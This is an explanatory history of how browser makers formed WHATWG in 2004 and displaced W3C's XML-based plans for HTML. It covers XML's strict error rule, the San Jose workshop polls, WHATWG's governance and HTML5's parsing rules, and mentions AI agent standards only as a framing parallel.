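# How browser makers took the HTML standard from W3C, and what it suggests for AI agent standards

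## Web standards before 2004: who wrote them and who had to follow

HTML (HyperText Markup Language) is the language of web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body that Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, published the HTML standard in the late 1990s. In 2004, people from the browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed a separate group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), and continued developing HTML there. W3C agreed in 2019 to stop publishing its own version, and browser makers now have the final say. Companies that build AI models have since begun to write the protocols that AI agents use to connect to tools and to one another, so HTML is a possible precedent for standards controlled by the firms that implement them.

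### Pages, engines and the DOM

An HTML page is plain text with tags in it. A sentence with a link looks like this:

```
<p>Read the <a href="rules.html">rules</a> first.</p>
```

The tags `<p>` and `</p>` mark where a paragraph begins and ends. The tags `<a>` and `</a>` do the same for a link, and the attribute `href` holds the link's destination. A pair of tags and everything between them make up an element.

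A browser's engine turns this text into a working page. Mozilla's Firefox uses an engine called Gecko, and Apple's Safari uses WebKit. The engine reads the tags and builds a tree in memory, which in this example is a paragraph containing some text, a link and some more text. Scripts on the page can read and change that tree, for instance to point the link somewhere else after a click. They do this through an interface called the Document Object Model (DOM), which also needs a standard so that the same script can work in every browser. W3C published the core of the DOM standard's third version in April 2004.

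An implementer is an organisation that builds the software a standard describes. For HTML, the main implementers are the makers of browser engines, and there have never been many of them. Page authors are far more numerous but have much less power. They can write whatever the standard allows, but readers get no benefit from a new element if the engines ignore it.

### A consortium of companies

W3C began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By October 2003 it had nearly 400 member organisations, and MIT ran it jointly with a European research consortium and Keio University in Japan (W3C 2003). Members pay an annual fee, which Berners-Lee's *W3C Membership* listed in 1995 as $50,000 for full members and $5,000 for affiliates, which had to gross less than $50 million. In return, members got, among other things, "a voice in setting directions and priorities". From January 2003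 W3C calculated the fee by multiplying a base of $57,500 by a factor for the member's type and revenue.

W3C accurately called itself an "international industry consortium". The International Telecommunication Union is based on a treaty between governments, and the members of the International Organization for Standardization are national standards bodies. W3C had neither kind of backing. Its Italian office said in a 2004 presentation that "W3C is not a standard organization". The office described W3C's finished documents, called Recommendations, as de facto standards that groups of experts had agreed on.

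A Recommendation took several steps. W3C gave the sequence, and OASIS's *W3C Standards Track*, a message on the mailing list of another standards consortium, gave the minimum periods under the 2004 rules:

1. W3C charters a Working Group, which publishes Working Drafts as it goes.
2. At Last Call, the group asks other W3C groups and the public for comments, for at least three weeks.
3. At Candidate Recommendation, W3C calls for implementations, to learn whether anyone can build the thing.
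4. At Proposed Recommendation, the members review the text for at least four weeks.
5. The Director (then Berners-Lee) endorses it, and it becomes a Recommendation.

The minimum periods added up to little time, but the work itself was slow. Dare Obasanjo, commenting on Gregorio's June 2004 blog post *3270 Redux*, wrote that getting from charter to Recommendation usually took three to five years.

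This process did not oblige anyone, including W3C members, to implement the resulting standard. The front page of the XML standard (W3C, 2004) describes W3C's role as "to draw attention to the specification and to promote its widespread deployment". The call for implementations was a weaker check than it sounds, because an implementation did not have to be a widely used browser.

W3C did have something to offer on patents. A standard that is free to read can still cost money to use if somebody owns a patent on a technique it requires. W3C approved a policy on this in May 2003. In its announcement, which survives in Times Higher Education's *World Wide Web Consortium Approves Patent Policy* (2003), W3C said the aim was to reduce the threat of patents that block key parts of the web. The version of 5 February 2004 is almost identical in wording.

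Under that policy (W3C, 2004), anyone who joins a Working Group agrees to license their "Essential Claims" without royalties to everyone in the world, whether or not they are W3C members. Essential Claims are the patent claims that an implementer of the Recommendation cannot avoid infringing. The commitment lasts for the life of the patents, even if the participant later leaves W3C. A participant can refuse to license particular claims by naming them within 150 days of the first public draft or, for material added later, within 60 days of Last Call. A participant can also avoid the obligation entirely by resigning within 90 days of the first public draft. If an owner will not license a patent on these terms, W3C convenes an advisory group, which may propose designing around the patent, ending the work or, as a last resort, accepting other terms.

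Members that stay out of a Working Group make no patent commitment, so the protection covers only patents held by the group's participants. It also applies only to W3C's own Recommendations, which presumably gave companies with large patent risks a reason to keep their standards work inside W3C.

### Why W3C turned from HTML to XML

XML, the Extensible Markup Language, looks like HTML but has no fixed list of elements. It is a set of rules for creating markup languages, such as those for invoices, mathematics or vector drawings. A program that can read XML can read the structure of any of them. W3C's XML group did not at first intend it for web pages. Its chair, Jon Bosak of Sun Microsystems, told colleagues that their charter was to serve applications HTML was not designed for, not to replace or extend HTML (Bosak 1997).

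Sixteen months later W3C had changed course. In May 1998 it brought together 68 people near San Francisco, including site designers, tool vendors and organisations that used HTML heavily. According to W3C's *Shaping the Future of HTML* (1998), they agreed that extending HTML 4.0 would be difficult and proposed a "fresh start": a suite of XML tag sets, each written by experts in its area, which designers could combine as needed. W3C expected this to take about 18 months. It accepted that browsers would support the old HTML for a long time, but said there was "no requirement for strict upwards compatibility" in the new language.

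W3C later listed the pressures behind the decision, two of which conflicted. Makers of phones, televisions and car systems wanted a smaller HTML for simple devices, while others wanted a bigger one with better forms, graphics, mathematics and support for commerce. One fixed vocabulary could not easily satisfy both, but a modular language might. In *The Future of HTML*, an IBM presentation at the workshop, Singer (1998) listed people's requirements for the next version and called them contradictory. They included both strict rules and "toleration of bad markup".

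In December 1999 W3C published HTML 4.01, a corrected edition of 4.0, and then stopped updating HTML. The following month it released XHTML 1.0, which is HTML 4 in XML syntax. The elements are the same, but an author must close every element, nest elements properly and put attribute values in quotation marks. W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Issues XHTML 1.0 as a Recommendation* (2000) included guidelines for writing XHTML that nearly all existing browsers could display, so authors could switch without losing readers.

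Browser makers did not object to XHTML 1.0 at this point. Microsoft was a member of the group that wrote it, and Netscape expected a "short, easy transition". Håkon Wium Lie, Opera's chief technical officer, said the format "fulfills the needs of the Web for years to come". Four years later, Opera was leading the opposition to W3C's next plans.

### The rule that one error stops the page

Suppose the line above is missing its `</a>`. An HTML browser guesses where the link ends and shows the page anyway. In XML, the same mistake is a "fatal error". W3C's *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (2008), like the editions before it, requires software to report the error and stop normal processing. The software may look for further errors, but it may not keep passing along the document's content and structure in the normal way. In a browser, the reader sees an error message, or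 at best the part of the page before the mistake.

Tim Bray proposed a strict rule for errors in XML, which he was helping to edit, on a W3C mailing list in April 1997. HTML had no rules for errors, Bray (1997) argued, so browser makers were stuck handling every malformed page that early versions of Netscape had managed to display. In effect, they had to follow the behavior of whichever browser had come to dominate. The rule would keep that from happening again with XML.

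Surprisingly, the big browser makers supported the rule. In May, Bray (1997) reported that Microsoft's representative was fully in favour and that Netscape, which had not yet joined the group, had made clear that it wanted the rule too. Each company could have rejected malformed pages on its own, but their engineers feared that somebody in marketing would see an advantage in accepting them, and that the others would then have to do the same. A mandatory rule would bind all of them at once. If no major browser displayed a malformed page, page authors would notice their mistakes before publishing. The evidence on Netscape is second-hand, though Bray (1999), in *Word and XML*, confirmed that "both the big boys asked for it", adding that the rule would probably have passed without them.

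The vote was 7 to 4, according to the W3C wiki page *DraconianErrorHandling*. James Clark, the group's technical lead, was on the losing side. He thought users and developers should choose what to do with invalid data, and planned to keep giving them that choice even if the standard forbade it.

Bray had defended the rule for XML only. In the May message, he wrote that it was too late for HTML and that forgiving browsers were "a major reason for the Web's success". XHTML nevertheless applied the rule to web pages, and in early 2004 two critics criticized it. Mark Pilgrim, a writer on web development, argued that the reader's software shouldn't enforce correctness, because the person who sees the error message usually can't fix it. Ian Hickson, then at Opera, argued that page authors will make mistakes whatever the standard forbids, so it should specify exactly how a browser must recover from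 each one. All browsers would then treat a broken page alike, and no dominant browser could set the rules by accident. Hickson's proposal answers Bray's complaint about HTML without penalizing readers for authors' mistakes, and it seems the stronger position for pages that millions of people write by hand. It is harder to implement, which is a fair objection from anyone building software for a small device.

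In practice, few web authors had to follow the strict rule. According to The History of the Web, most browsers were adopting XHTML by 2004, but Internet Explorer, by far the most widely used, was not. To reach Internet Explorer's users, sites had to send XHTML labeled as ordinary HTML, which browsers then read with their usual tolerance for errors. Microsoft had helped write XHTML 1.0 and had asked for XML's strictness, but W3C had no way to make the company implement either in how its browser handled web pages.

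### XForms and XHTML 2

XForms 1.0, which became a Recommendation on 14 October 2003, was W3C's replacement for HTML forms. An HTML form mixes its purpose with its appearance, and in 2003 it needed scripts to check what people entered. XForms split a form into three parts: a model of its purpose, the data (in XML) and the controls on the screen. An author could declare that a field must hold an email address, or that a card number is unnecessary if the customer pays cash, and the software would do the checking. The same form could then work on a desktop computer, on a phone or with a screen reader for blind users.

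W3C said in its announcement that none of its specifications had ever been so widely implemented so early. The implementations it cited were mostly special-purpose software, such as a server program from the German firm Chibacon and an experimental browser from Helsinki University of Technology. The working group's members came from IBM, Oracle, SAP, Sun, Adobe, Novell and several smaller forms companies, and none came from the makers of the leading browsers.

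XHTML 2 was meant to be the fresh start that the 1998 workshop had asked for. When the first public draft came out in August 2002, *Next-Generation HTML on Its Way* (Dyck, 2002) noted that XHTML 1.0 had not yet caught on. The sixth draft followed in July 2004, and its design aims included more structure and less presentation, better accessibility, device independence, and less scripting (Cover Pages, 2004). Its editors included staff of Opera and of Netscape's parent AOL, so the browser companies were divided over XHTML 2 even then.

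Some of the changes were clear improvements. In HTML, a picture that fails to load leaves only a short plain-text substitute. In XHTML 2, any element could name a picture as its source, and if the picture was unavailable, the reader would see the element's own content, with its formatting and links. Any element could also be a link. Other changes renamed familiar elements. For example, `hr`, the horizontal line, became `separator`, on the grounds that it didn't have to be horizontal or a line. XForms replaced HTML forms, and a new event system replaced the old one.

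In its July draft, W3C (2004) justified breaking with older pages by arguing that more than 95% of browsers in use could already process new XML languages using stylesheets. Given Internet Explorer's market share, that figure must have included it, although it could only lay out unfamiliar XML and did not support XHTML. Layout was also the easy part of supporting a new language. W3C conceded that XForms and the new events would not work until browsers added them, so this plan too depended on the browser makers.

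### Whose needs the XML course served

The members who wanted XML had good reasons. Ericsson saw XML as a way to bring the phone web and the desktop web together, since phones already used an XML-based language. Phones of the time had little memory, and a strict syntax let them do without the bulky code that desktop browsers used to repair bad pages. Companies that kept their data in XML wanted to check it, transform it and publish it with the same tools. Some of this worked out, and W3C (2007) later pointed to real use of XHTML on mobile devices, on servers and inside large organisations.

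Steven Pemberton, who chaired the HTML Working Group, argued in CWI's *XHTML and the W3C Architecture* (2006) that browser makers were one community among several with a stake in HTML, along with specialists in accessibility, the world's languages and small devices. "Everyone feels they own HTML", he wrote. He argued that a design based only on browser makers' requirements would end up as "`<blink>` writ large", referring to the tag for flashing text that Netscape had added on its own in the 1990s. This is a serious point about who should have a say in a standard, but it does not address the difficulty that only browser makers could put the standard into browsers.

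Gregorio, a software developer, gave the harshest reading of the same facts. He argued that IBM, SAP and Oracle backed XForms because they wanted a successor to the IBM 3270, the terminal on which office staff had filled in mainframe screens for decades. In his view, they were designing for company networks, and W3C was putting their needs ahead of the public web's. His claim about their motives is a guess, but the testimonials W3C published with XForms lend it some support. SAP wrote of the "enterprise developer", and a standards body for British financial services wrote about applications for financial products. But these were paying members with real forms to process, and a consortium exists to serve its members.

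In the 2007 announcement, W3C explained that browser makers had been slow to adopt XHTML because the web already held an enormous number of pages in some variety of HTML, and that this gave authors who wrote for desktop readers little reason to switch. XHTML 2, which W3C left unfinished when the group's charter expired, required more of both browser makers and authors than XHTML 1.0 had. In June 2004, Opera and Mozilla asked a W3C workshop to build on HTML instead and lost the poll. By then, HTML had gone four and a half years without a new version.

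## The June 2004 workshop and the founding of WHATWG

W3C held its Workshop on Web Applications and Compound Documents at Adobe's offices in San Jose, California, on 1 and 2 June 2004. It wanted to find out whether either subject needed new standards. Web applications are pages that work like programs, such as online shops, calendars and maps. A compound document mixes several markup languages, such as XHTML for text and SVG, W3C's XML language, for vector graphics. On the second day, Opera and Mozilla lost a poll on extending HTML. Hickson announced WHATWG two days later, on 4 June.

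### Who attended

Dean Jackson of W3C's staff ran the workshop with Jon Ferraiolo of Adobe. *The W3C Workshop on Web Applications and Compound Documents* (Jackson, 2004) lists 43 position papers. Several came from phone makers and mobile networks, including Nokia, Motorola, Sony Ericsson and Vodafone. Others came from IBM, Sun, SAP, Adobe and Microsoft, from smaller companies that sold XForms or SVG software, from W3C's own staff, and from six people listed as independent.

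W3C opened the workshop to non-members and charged no fee (W3C, 2004). It had about 100 places, with at most three per organisation. Attendees had to submit a position paper and, as Jackson told one mailing list, get the committee's approval. About 60 people attended. Apple is not on the list of position papers, so presumably nobody from Apple attended, although two of its engineers were among WHATWG's first members.

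### What Opera and Mozilla proposed

The two browser makers opened their joint paper by warning of a "rising threat of single-vendor solutions" for web applications, a passage SitePoint's *whats going on* quoted that month. They wanted browsers to ship with a first version of a shared alternative, ideally before the end of 2004. SitePoint took the threat to be XAML, the language Microsoft was designing for program interfaces in its next version of Windows (code-named Longhorn), and perhaps Macromedia's Flash. At the workshop, Alex Hopmann of Microsoft confirmed that the company had no plans to submit XAML to W3C.

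The paper had seven principles, which O'Reilly reprints in an excerpt from the book *HTML5: Up and Running*:

1. **Backward compatibility.** New technology should build on what authors already know: HTML, stylesheets, the DOM and JavaScript. Authors should be able to get the basic features working in Internet Explorer 6 with scripts and stylesheets, without a binary plug-in.
2. **Well-defined error handling.** Standards should cover errors in enough detail that browser makers need not invent their own rules or copy a competitor's.
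3. **No exposing users to authors' errors.** Browsers should mostly recover gracefully from a mistake, and the standard should specify exactly how.
4. **Practical use.** Every feature needs a use case, preferably a real site where authors had resorted to a poor workaround. A use case does not automatically earn a feature.
5. **Scripting is here to stay.** Authors should still avoid it where markup is more convenient.
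6. **No device-specific profiles.** The desktop and mobile versions of a browser should support the same features.
7. **Open process.** The public should always be able to see the mailing lists, archives and drafts.

The principles on errors were Hickson's answer to XML's rule that a single mistake stops a page from displaying. The principle on device profiles contradicted what the phone companies wanted from the workshop. The first principle was the most ambitious, because it required making new features work in Internet Explorer without Microsoft's help. Hickson's example was a set of scripts by the developer Dean Edwards, confusingly named "IE 7", which made Internet Explorer handle stylesheet features that Microsoft had not built.

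### The arguments in the room

According to draft minutes of the first day (W3C, 2004), Opera's Håkon Wium Lie opened the joint presentation by showing the game Lemmings running in HTML and JavaScript. Hickson then argued that people who opened an SVG or XForms page in the browsers of the day would see only text, and that starting over with those formats would take years, whereas web authors already knew HTML.

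Few of the other speakers were persuaded. Chris Lilley of W3C said half of Internet Explorer 6's users had upgraded to it rather than getting it with Windows, and called it "incredibly shortsighted" not to plan for what would follow Longhorn's release. Mark Birbeck, whose company made XForms software, wanted to work only on what browsers couldn't already do. T. V. Raman of IBM thought the web had stagnated because everyone had concentrated on browsers, and said, "Don't let the browser do the leading, let the W3C".

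Two of the arguments against building on HTML and scripts drew on some practical experience. Matt May, who worked on accessibility at W3C, had built the interface of an online grocer in the late 1990s and confessed that he had helped to break the web. He said JavaScript gave programmers so many ways to do the same thing that software for disabled users could not determine what a page was meant to do. He wanted the common cases in markup so that such software could find them. John Boyer, who worked on declarative forms, described a trial for Nike. Nike's in-house team wanted a month to find out how to build a demonstration with HTML, JavaScript and Java. Boyer's colleague delivered one the same day using declarative markup, in which the author states what a form should do and leaves the steps to the software. This is a vendor's story about its own product. May's point is harder to dismiss,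 but it applies more to scripts than to HTML, and Opera and Mozilla also wanted markup to replace scripts where it could.

The phone companies had a more immediate problem. *Sony Ericsson position paper* (Stark, 2004) explained that the company's phones supported XHTML, SVG and SMIL (a W3C language for timed multimedia) in three separate programs, while customers wanted pages that combined them. Stark asked for a profile, an agreed selection of standards that every phone would support. David Baron of Mozilla disliked the idea because he saw the web as universal access to information, and a document written for one class of device does not fit that view.

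Microsoft's position was mixed. Hopmann thought W3C should stay with declarative formats, and said that standards for programming interfaces would fail because they were complex, fragile and bad for security. In his report of the first day, Hickson wrote that Red Hat and Sun agreed that nobody could standardise an interface for sophisticated applications, and that he did too. Gerald Bauer, who promoted rival technology, quoted the report in *Ian "Hixie" Hickson Reports On The W3C Rich Client Workshop* to attack it. He thought the three companies were protecting their own platforms. Hickson worded his question for the next day's polls to exclude interfaces for sophisticated applications.

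### Three straw polls

Jackson put two questions to the room at the end of the second day, and Hickson put the third. W3C reported these totals:

| Should W3C... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| write a specification combining profiles of XHTML, SVG, CSS, SMIL and XForms, mainly for mobile devices, with a test suite? | 19 | 0 |
| start that work as soon as possible? | 21 | 0 |
| charter a group on use cases for web applications and a roadmap? | 23 | 2 |
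| start that work as soon as possible? | 23 | 2 |
| extend HTML, CSS and the DOM for "medium level" web applications? | 8 | 11 |
| extend only HTML and CSS for them? | 8 | 14 |

People remember the last two rows. With the DOM taken out, support stayed at eight and opposition grew by three, even though several speakers had objected to anything that encouraged more scripting. The opponents seem to have objected mostly to extending HTML at all, and Hickson understood them that way too. *Is W3C a loving mother?* (Bicking, 2004) quotes a recap in which he wrote that about 11 people "actively thought that the W3C should not work on it". He added that Steven Pemberton had reminded the room of W3C's decision, six years earlier, to leave HTML behind.

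The 19 to 0 result is weaker than it looks, because nobody asked whether there should be a profile at all. According to the draft minutes quoted in Baron (2004), Steve Zilles, an independent participant, asked who thought W3C should do the work "if there is to be a profile". Nineteen people chose W3C and nobody chose another body. Baron, who thought there shouldn't be a profile, did not vote. Ying (2004), of the phone software company Openwave, supported the work but wanted to begin with just XHTML and SVG.

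Baron counted about 46 people in the room, so on both versions of the HTML question more than half did not vote. The organisers then closed the session half an hour early, which Baron resented because it left little time to discuss the results.

### What the polls decided

Jackson, a W3C staff member, wrote the workshop summary, which stated that the results were "not binding". Some participants did not represent a W3C member, and most of W3C's nearly 400 members had sent nobody. Popular accounts nevertheless present the outcome as a vote by W3C. O'Reilly's excerpt attributes the summary to "the W3C's members" and describes the losing side, "faced with this decision", as choosing between giving up and leaving. Slashdot's *Mozilla, Opera Form Group to Develop Web App Specs* referred to a possible rift with "other W3C members".

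Winning the poll would not have committed W3C either. Dare Obasanjo pointed out in a comment on Gregorio's post that W3C held a workshop before chartering a working group, and he saw no chance of it "accepting" anybody's proposal at that stage. The group would then have needed several years to produce a Recommendation. Opera and Mozilla wanted to ship something that year, so W3C would probably have been too slow for them even if they had won the poll.

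The polls still mattered because W3C's staff acted on them. Jackson wrote that W3C would probably charter work in the two areas with overwhelming support. He said it did not intend to put resources into extending HTML and CSS for web applications, beyond what existing groups were doing. W3C then started developing a new activity called Web Applications, with one group planned for combined documents on mobile devices and another to examine the requirements of web applications. Baron and his colleagues had judged W3C's direction correctly.

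Mozilla's people attributed the result to W3C's membership. Baron wrote that W3C was a consortium that "does what its members want it to do", and that most members now cared about closed settings such as company networks and phone services. Brendan Eich, who had created JavaScript, was ruder in *The non-world non-wide non-web*. He called a new web based on XHTML, SVG, SMIL and XForms "just that — a dream", and thought web authors would keep writing for whatever browsers their readers had.

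Hickson reported that all the browser makers present favoured some variant of the Opera and Mozilla ideas but were "easily out-numbered by the non-browser members", according to excerpts in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*. W3C published only vote totals, so nobody can check his account against individual votes. The remarks by Microsoft's representatives in the minutes are partly consistent with it. Tantek Çelik, who represented Microsoft in the HTML Working Group, wanted to finish and fix HTML 4 and XHTML 1, but said that most of the group was interested in XHTML 2 instead. But Hopmann disliked programming interfaces, which would have been a reason to vote against the DOM extensions. Hickson also seems to have meant only desktop browser makers, since representatives of Openwave and Access, which made phone browsers, spoke in favour of combining W3C's formats.

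If Hickson was right, the poll gave equal weight to everyone with an interest in web applications, including the many who would never have to build HTML into a browser. A poll like that is a reasonable way to find out what an industry wants, but it is a poor guide to what will ship, and the people who lost the vote could go ahead anyway.

### The announcement of 4 June

After the workshop, Hickson considered three options, which Gregorio quoted. Opera and Mozilla could develop their own specifications in public and submit them to a standards body once they had implementations. They could develop the specifications in public without involving a standards body at all. Or they could join whatever group W3C set up and implement the result years later, knowing that few people would use it because it would not work in Internet Explorer 6.

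They took the first course. In WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), Hickson described the group as a "loose, unofficial, and open collaboration" of browser makers and interested parties. It would write specifications "with the intention of submitting the results to a standards organisation", where they would become the basis for formally extending HTML. Udell (2004) quoted a similar promise from WHATWG's home page, which also said that many members were active supporters of W3C. Neither text gave a date for the submission. The home page said only that it would happen at "an appropriate level of maturity", which WHATWG would judge for itself.

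The announcement also shows that the split began before the polls. Hickson wrote that it followed several months of work by private e-mail, mostly on extending HTML 4's forms without breaking existing pages. A draft of that work, called Web Forms 2.0, existed before the workshop, and Gregorio had described it as a direct reaction to XForms. Losing the vote gave the browser makers a reason to go public with the work and removed any hope that W3C would soon take it up.

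Apple was adding its own HTML extensions to Safari for Dashboard, a feature of its Mac operating system. Tim Bray, who had pushed for strict error handling in XML, soon asked how this differed from what Netscape and Microsoft had done to each other in 1996. Jon Udell answered that this time several browser makers were cooperating, while Microsoft had frozen Internet Explorer and regarded web applications as a dead end. That distinction is fair, but it depends on the browser makers continuing to cooperate, which nothing bound them to do.

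### One editor and a few invited members

WHATWG's charter dates from the launch. Anyone could subscribe to the public mailing list and comment on the drafts, without paying a fee or belonging to a company. Hickson, the editor, made the decisions, and there were no ballots. Shaver (2010) quoted the rule that editors "should reflect the consensus opinion of the working group", but were responsible for breaking the deadlock when the group could not agree. This gave Hickson a great deal of discretion, because he decided both what the consensus was and what to do without one.

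A small group, which the charter called the members, oversaw the editor and provided "overall guidance". People could join only by invitation. Masinter (2009) listed nine members, two of whom had joined after the launch, so there were originally seven: Eich, Baron and Johnny Stenback from Mozilla, Lie and Hickson from Opera, and David Hyatt and Maciej Stachowiak from Apple. Dean Edwards, who wrote the Internet Explorer scripts, joined later in June 2004.

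Jim Ley, an independent developer who had submitted a paper to the workshop, soon complained on the mailing list that he disagreed with the Opera and Mozilla paper, as had most people in San Jose, and asked where the list had agreed to it. Hickson (2004) replied that it hadn't. He said the paper and the charter were the framework for the work and "not up for discussion", and that the list's consensus guided only the editing of the specifications. He added that people who did not want to extend HTML would never be satisfied with WHATWG. When Ley asked how the members had reached their own consensus, Hickson (2004), in *Suggested changes to Web Forms 2.0*, answered that they had done so "over a beer in a San Jose bar, if I'm not mistaken."

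Hickson had a point, since a group formed to extend HTML could not reasonably let its mailing list vote to abandon HTML. W3C's groups also have charters that limit their scope, but W3C's members review those charters, whereas seven people from three companies had written WHATWG's charter for themselves. Thomas (2007), in *Corrections and clarifications to the WhatWG charter*, noticed that its wording reserved membership for representatives of browser makers. Edwards was already an exception, but the rule as written excluded developers of accessibility software, who had the kind of concern that May had raised at the workshop.

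The members' power over the editor was unclear. Atkins (2010), a regular contributor, wrote that they could officially override Hickson or make him step down, though they had never done so. Mike Shaver of Mozilla replied that this was news to him, and he doubted that the charter's wording allowed it. Asked how the members would decide this, Atkins joked that he believed it was a "knife fight to first blood".

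Hickson (2008) described the members' role more modestly in March 2008, when he told the list that Anne van Kesteren had joined them. He called the members the people he had to answer to as editor, and wrote that they existed to "make sure I don't become evil and biased somehow" and didn't do much. Dan Brickley, another subscriber, asked where the members held their discussions and whether they left a paper trail. In *Administrivia*, Hickson (2008) replied, "There's no public accountability for this group, no", and compared the members to W3C's staff, except that nobody paid them.

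Brickley rejected the comparison, answering that W3C's staff had named roles under a documented process and reported regularly to the people they served. Hickson said that everything the members decided was announced on the mailing list, and that their only decision in two years had been to invite van Kesteren. The members therefore had little to hide, but they had also gone two years without formally using whatever power they had over the editor. Browser makers had a stronger check because they could decline to build what Hickson wrote. Page authors and everyone else on the list had no equivalent. WHATWG formalized the browser makers' authority only in 2017, when it created the Steering Group.

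### Microsoft stays out

Neither the 2004 membership nor the 2009 list included anyone from Microsoft. In the announcement, Hickson named Safari, Mozilla and Opera as the particular targets for the new specifications, but not Internet Explorer, the browser most people used.

WHATWG also had no patent policy like the one W3C had adopted the year before. In *Is this introducing incompatibilities with future W3C work*, a June 2004 exchange with van Kesteren (2004), a subscriber complained that the group had still given out no information on patents. Microsoft later cited this gap as its reason for not joining, but in 2004 it had a simpler one. Hopmann had told the workshop that Microsoft was still investing in Internet Explorer but that its team was busy with security, while new interface work was going into Longhorn.

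Hickson therefore planned without Microsoft. In August he told Ley that he saw no evidence that Microsoft would make any relevant improvement to Internet Explorer's support for standards "in the next half-decade". Until it did, Internet Explorer's users could get WHATWG's features only through scripts like those Edwards wrote. Raman had warned at the workshop that such scripts broke quickly because nobody tested them properly.

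## 2004 to 2009: how the browser makers' HTML displaced XHTML 2

The browsers made by WHATWG's founders had very few users. A week before the group's launch, the web analytics company OneStat.com estimated worldwide usage shares of 93.9% for Internet Explorer, 2.1% for Mozilla, 1.02% for Opera 7 and 0.71% for Apple's Safari (*Microsoft's Internet Explorer global usage share is 93.9 percent according to OneStat.com*, 2004). The founders' browsers therefore had a little under 4% between them. OneStat sampled 20,000 visitors from each of 100 countries, which gives a small country as much weight as a large one, but WebSideStory's figures for the United States look similar. On 4 June 2004, the day Hickson announced WHATWG, WebSideStory measured Internet Explorer at 95.48%, all Netscape and Mozilla browsers at 3.53% and everything else at 0.95%, according to Daily Research News Online's *Competition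 For Internet Explorer* (2004).

Microsoft, the dominant browser maker, stayed out of the breakaway, so it did not begin as rule by dominant firms. But the founders were in a stronger position than their market shares suggest, because they built three of the four main desktop browser engines and Microsoft was adding little to the fourth.

Their shares also grew during the contest over HTML. Internet Explorer had held more than 95% of the US market for two years, as CRN's *IE's Market Share Drops, Security Gaffes To Blame* (2004) reported. Its share had fallen to 91.80% by 3 December 2004, a few weeks after Mozilla released Firefox 1.0, and was below 90% in both major surveys by March 2005, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (2005). WebSideStory attributed the initial decline to security worries, so the founders seem to have gained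 influence for reasons that had little to do with HTML.

In 2004 other browsers' innovations still depended on reaching Internet Explorer's users. Isolani's *WHAT about Internet Explorer* (2004), a web developer's commentary from the week after the launch, concluded that these innovations would not catch on across the web unless they were compatible with Internet Explorer 6.

### Keeping old pages working

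WHATWG's technical strategy followed the first two principles of the San Jose paper, backward compatibility and well-defined error handling. Two WHATWG members later wrote this approach down for W3C. *HTML Design Principles* (van Kesteren and Stachowiak, 2007) says browsers should be able to treat any existing HTML page as HTML 5 and get the results its author and readers would expect. Where old pages relied on a browser's quirks, the standard would usually have to include those quirks.

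For new features, the principle was that pages should "degrade gracefully" in older browsers. HTML browsers had always ignored tags they did not recognise and displayed the text between them. An author could therefore write this:

```
<canvas>Sales rose by a third in May.</canvas>
```

A browser that supports `canvas`, an element on which scripts can draw, shows the drawing. An older browser shows the fallback sentence placed inside the element. The same page works in both, and nobody sees an error.

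The principles also favoured adopting what authors already did. Many had switched to XHTML's `<br/>` for line breaks while labelling their pages as ordinary HTML. HTML 5 accepted that form alongside the older `<br>`, so these authors could move to HTML 5 without rewriting those tags.

Keeping HTML compatible with existing pages makes mistakes permanent once enough pages depend on them. *Ten years of WHATWG* (Lawson, 2014) quotes Hickson's favourite example, the `pushState()` function. One of its arguments does nothing, but WHATWG could not remove the argument because major sites had started using the function before the design was finished.

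### A misnested tag in HTML and in XML

Error handling is easiest to see in an example. In WHATWG's current rules, WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the most familiar kind of faulty markup is this:

```
<p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p>
```

The tag `<b>` starts bold text and `<i>` starts italics. The bold text ends before the italics that began inside it, so the two elements overlap, and branches of a tree cannot overlap.

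The parser, the part of the engine that builds the tree, keeps two lists as it reads. One is a stack of the elements that are currently open. The other is a list of active formatting elements, such as bold and italics, that the author has started and not yet ended. It proceeds as follows:

1. It reads as far as "3" without trouble. The stack now holds `html`, `body`, `p`, `b` and `i` (the parser supplies the first two itself if the author left them out). The formatting list holds `b` and `i`.
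2. It meets `</b>` while `i` is still open. It runs a procedure that WHATWG named the "adoption agency algorithm", which in this simple case takes both `i` and `b` off the stack but removes only `b` from the formatting list.
3. It meets "4". Since `i` is on the formatting list but no longer on the stack, it creates a second `i` element inside the paragraph and puts the "4" there.
4. It meets `</i>`, which closes the second `i`, and then adds "5" to the paragraph as plain text.

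The finished tree looks like this:

```
p
├─ 1
├─ b
│  ├─ 2
│  └─ i
│     └─ 3
├─ i
│  └─ 4
└─ 5
```

The 2 is bold, the 3 is bold and italic, the 4 is italic, and the other two are plain. This is almost certainly what the author wanted, and every engine that follows the rules builds the same tree.

An XML parser cannot get past the second step. Under W3C's XML standard, an element that starts inside another must end inside it, so the `</b>` is a fatal error. At best, the reader sees "123" and an error message.

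HTML 4.01 did not specify how to display the fragment, because the fragment was invalid and the standard did not cover invalid markup. Discussing almost the same markup on a W3C mailing list, Taylor asked what the standard specified about displaying it and answered, "Nothing at all." HTML 4 was formally an application of SGML, an older and more elaborate markup system, but WHATWG notes that few browsers, if any, ever read HTML by SGML's rules. Each browser maker had devised its own ways of repairing invalid markup and studied its competitors'.

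WHATWG had a first draft of its parsing rules ready in February 2006. According to *HTML5 parser*, a page on the Japanese wiki SuikaWiki, the rules came from reverse-engineering the existing browsers. This approach saved web authors work. But the browsers differed in their details, so the rules matched none of them exactly, and all the major browser makers eventually had to rewrite their parsers.

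Some of the rules are ugly for the same reason. Suppose that an author starts bold text inside a table, outside any cell, and then adds some words after the last row:

```
<table><b><tr><td>aaa</td></tr>bbb</table>ccc
```

The "bbb" moves above the table and becomes bold, while the "aaa" stays in its cell and is not bold. WHATWG concedes that error handling in tables is "for historical reasons, especially strange". This would be a poor rule for a new language, but a different one could have changed how old pages looked.

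HTML5's rules for handling invalid markup were useful before the standard was finished. W3C's *Why HTML 5 Specification Matters* describes a browser failing on a site with such markup. Apple's Dave Hyatt wrote, "Easy, the html5 spec covers this", and fixed the bug by following the draft.

A reader replied that the post was one-sided because silent error handling also has consequences. The objection has some merit, because if every browser repairs a page, its author may never find out that it is broken. WHATWG responded by separating the rules for pages from the rules for browsers. Misnested tags are still an error, and a conformance checker (a program that tests pages for mistakes) must report that a page contains errors. An author who never runs a checker will miss the report, but readers can still use the page.

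### The order of priority

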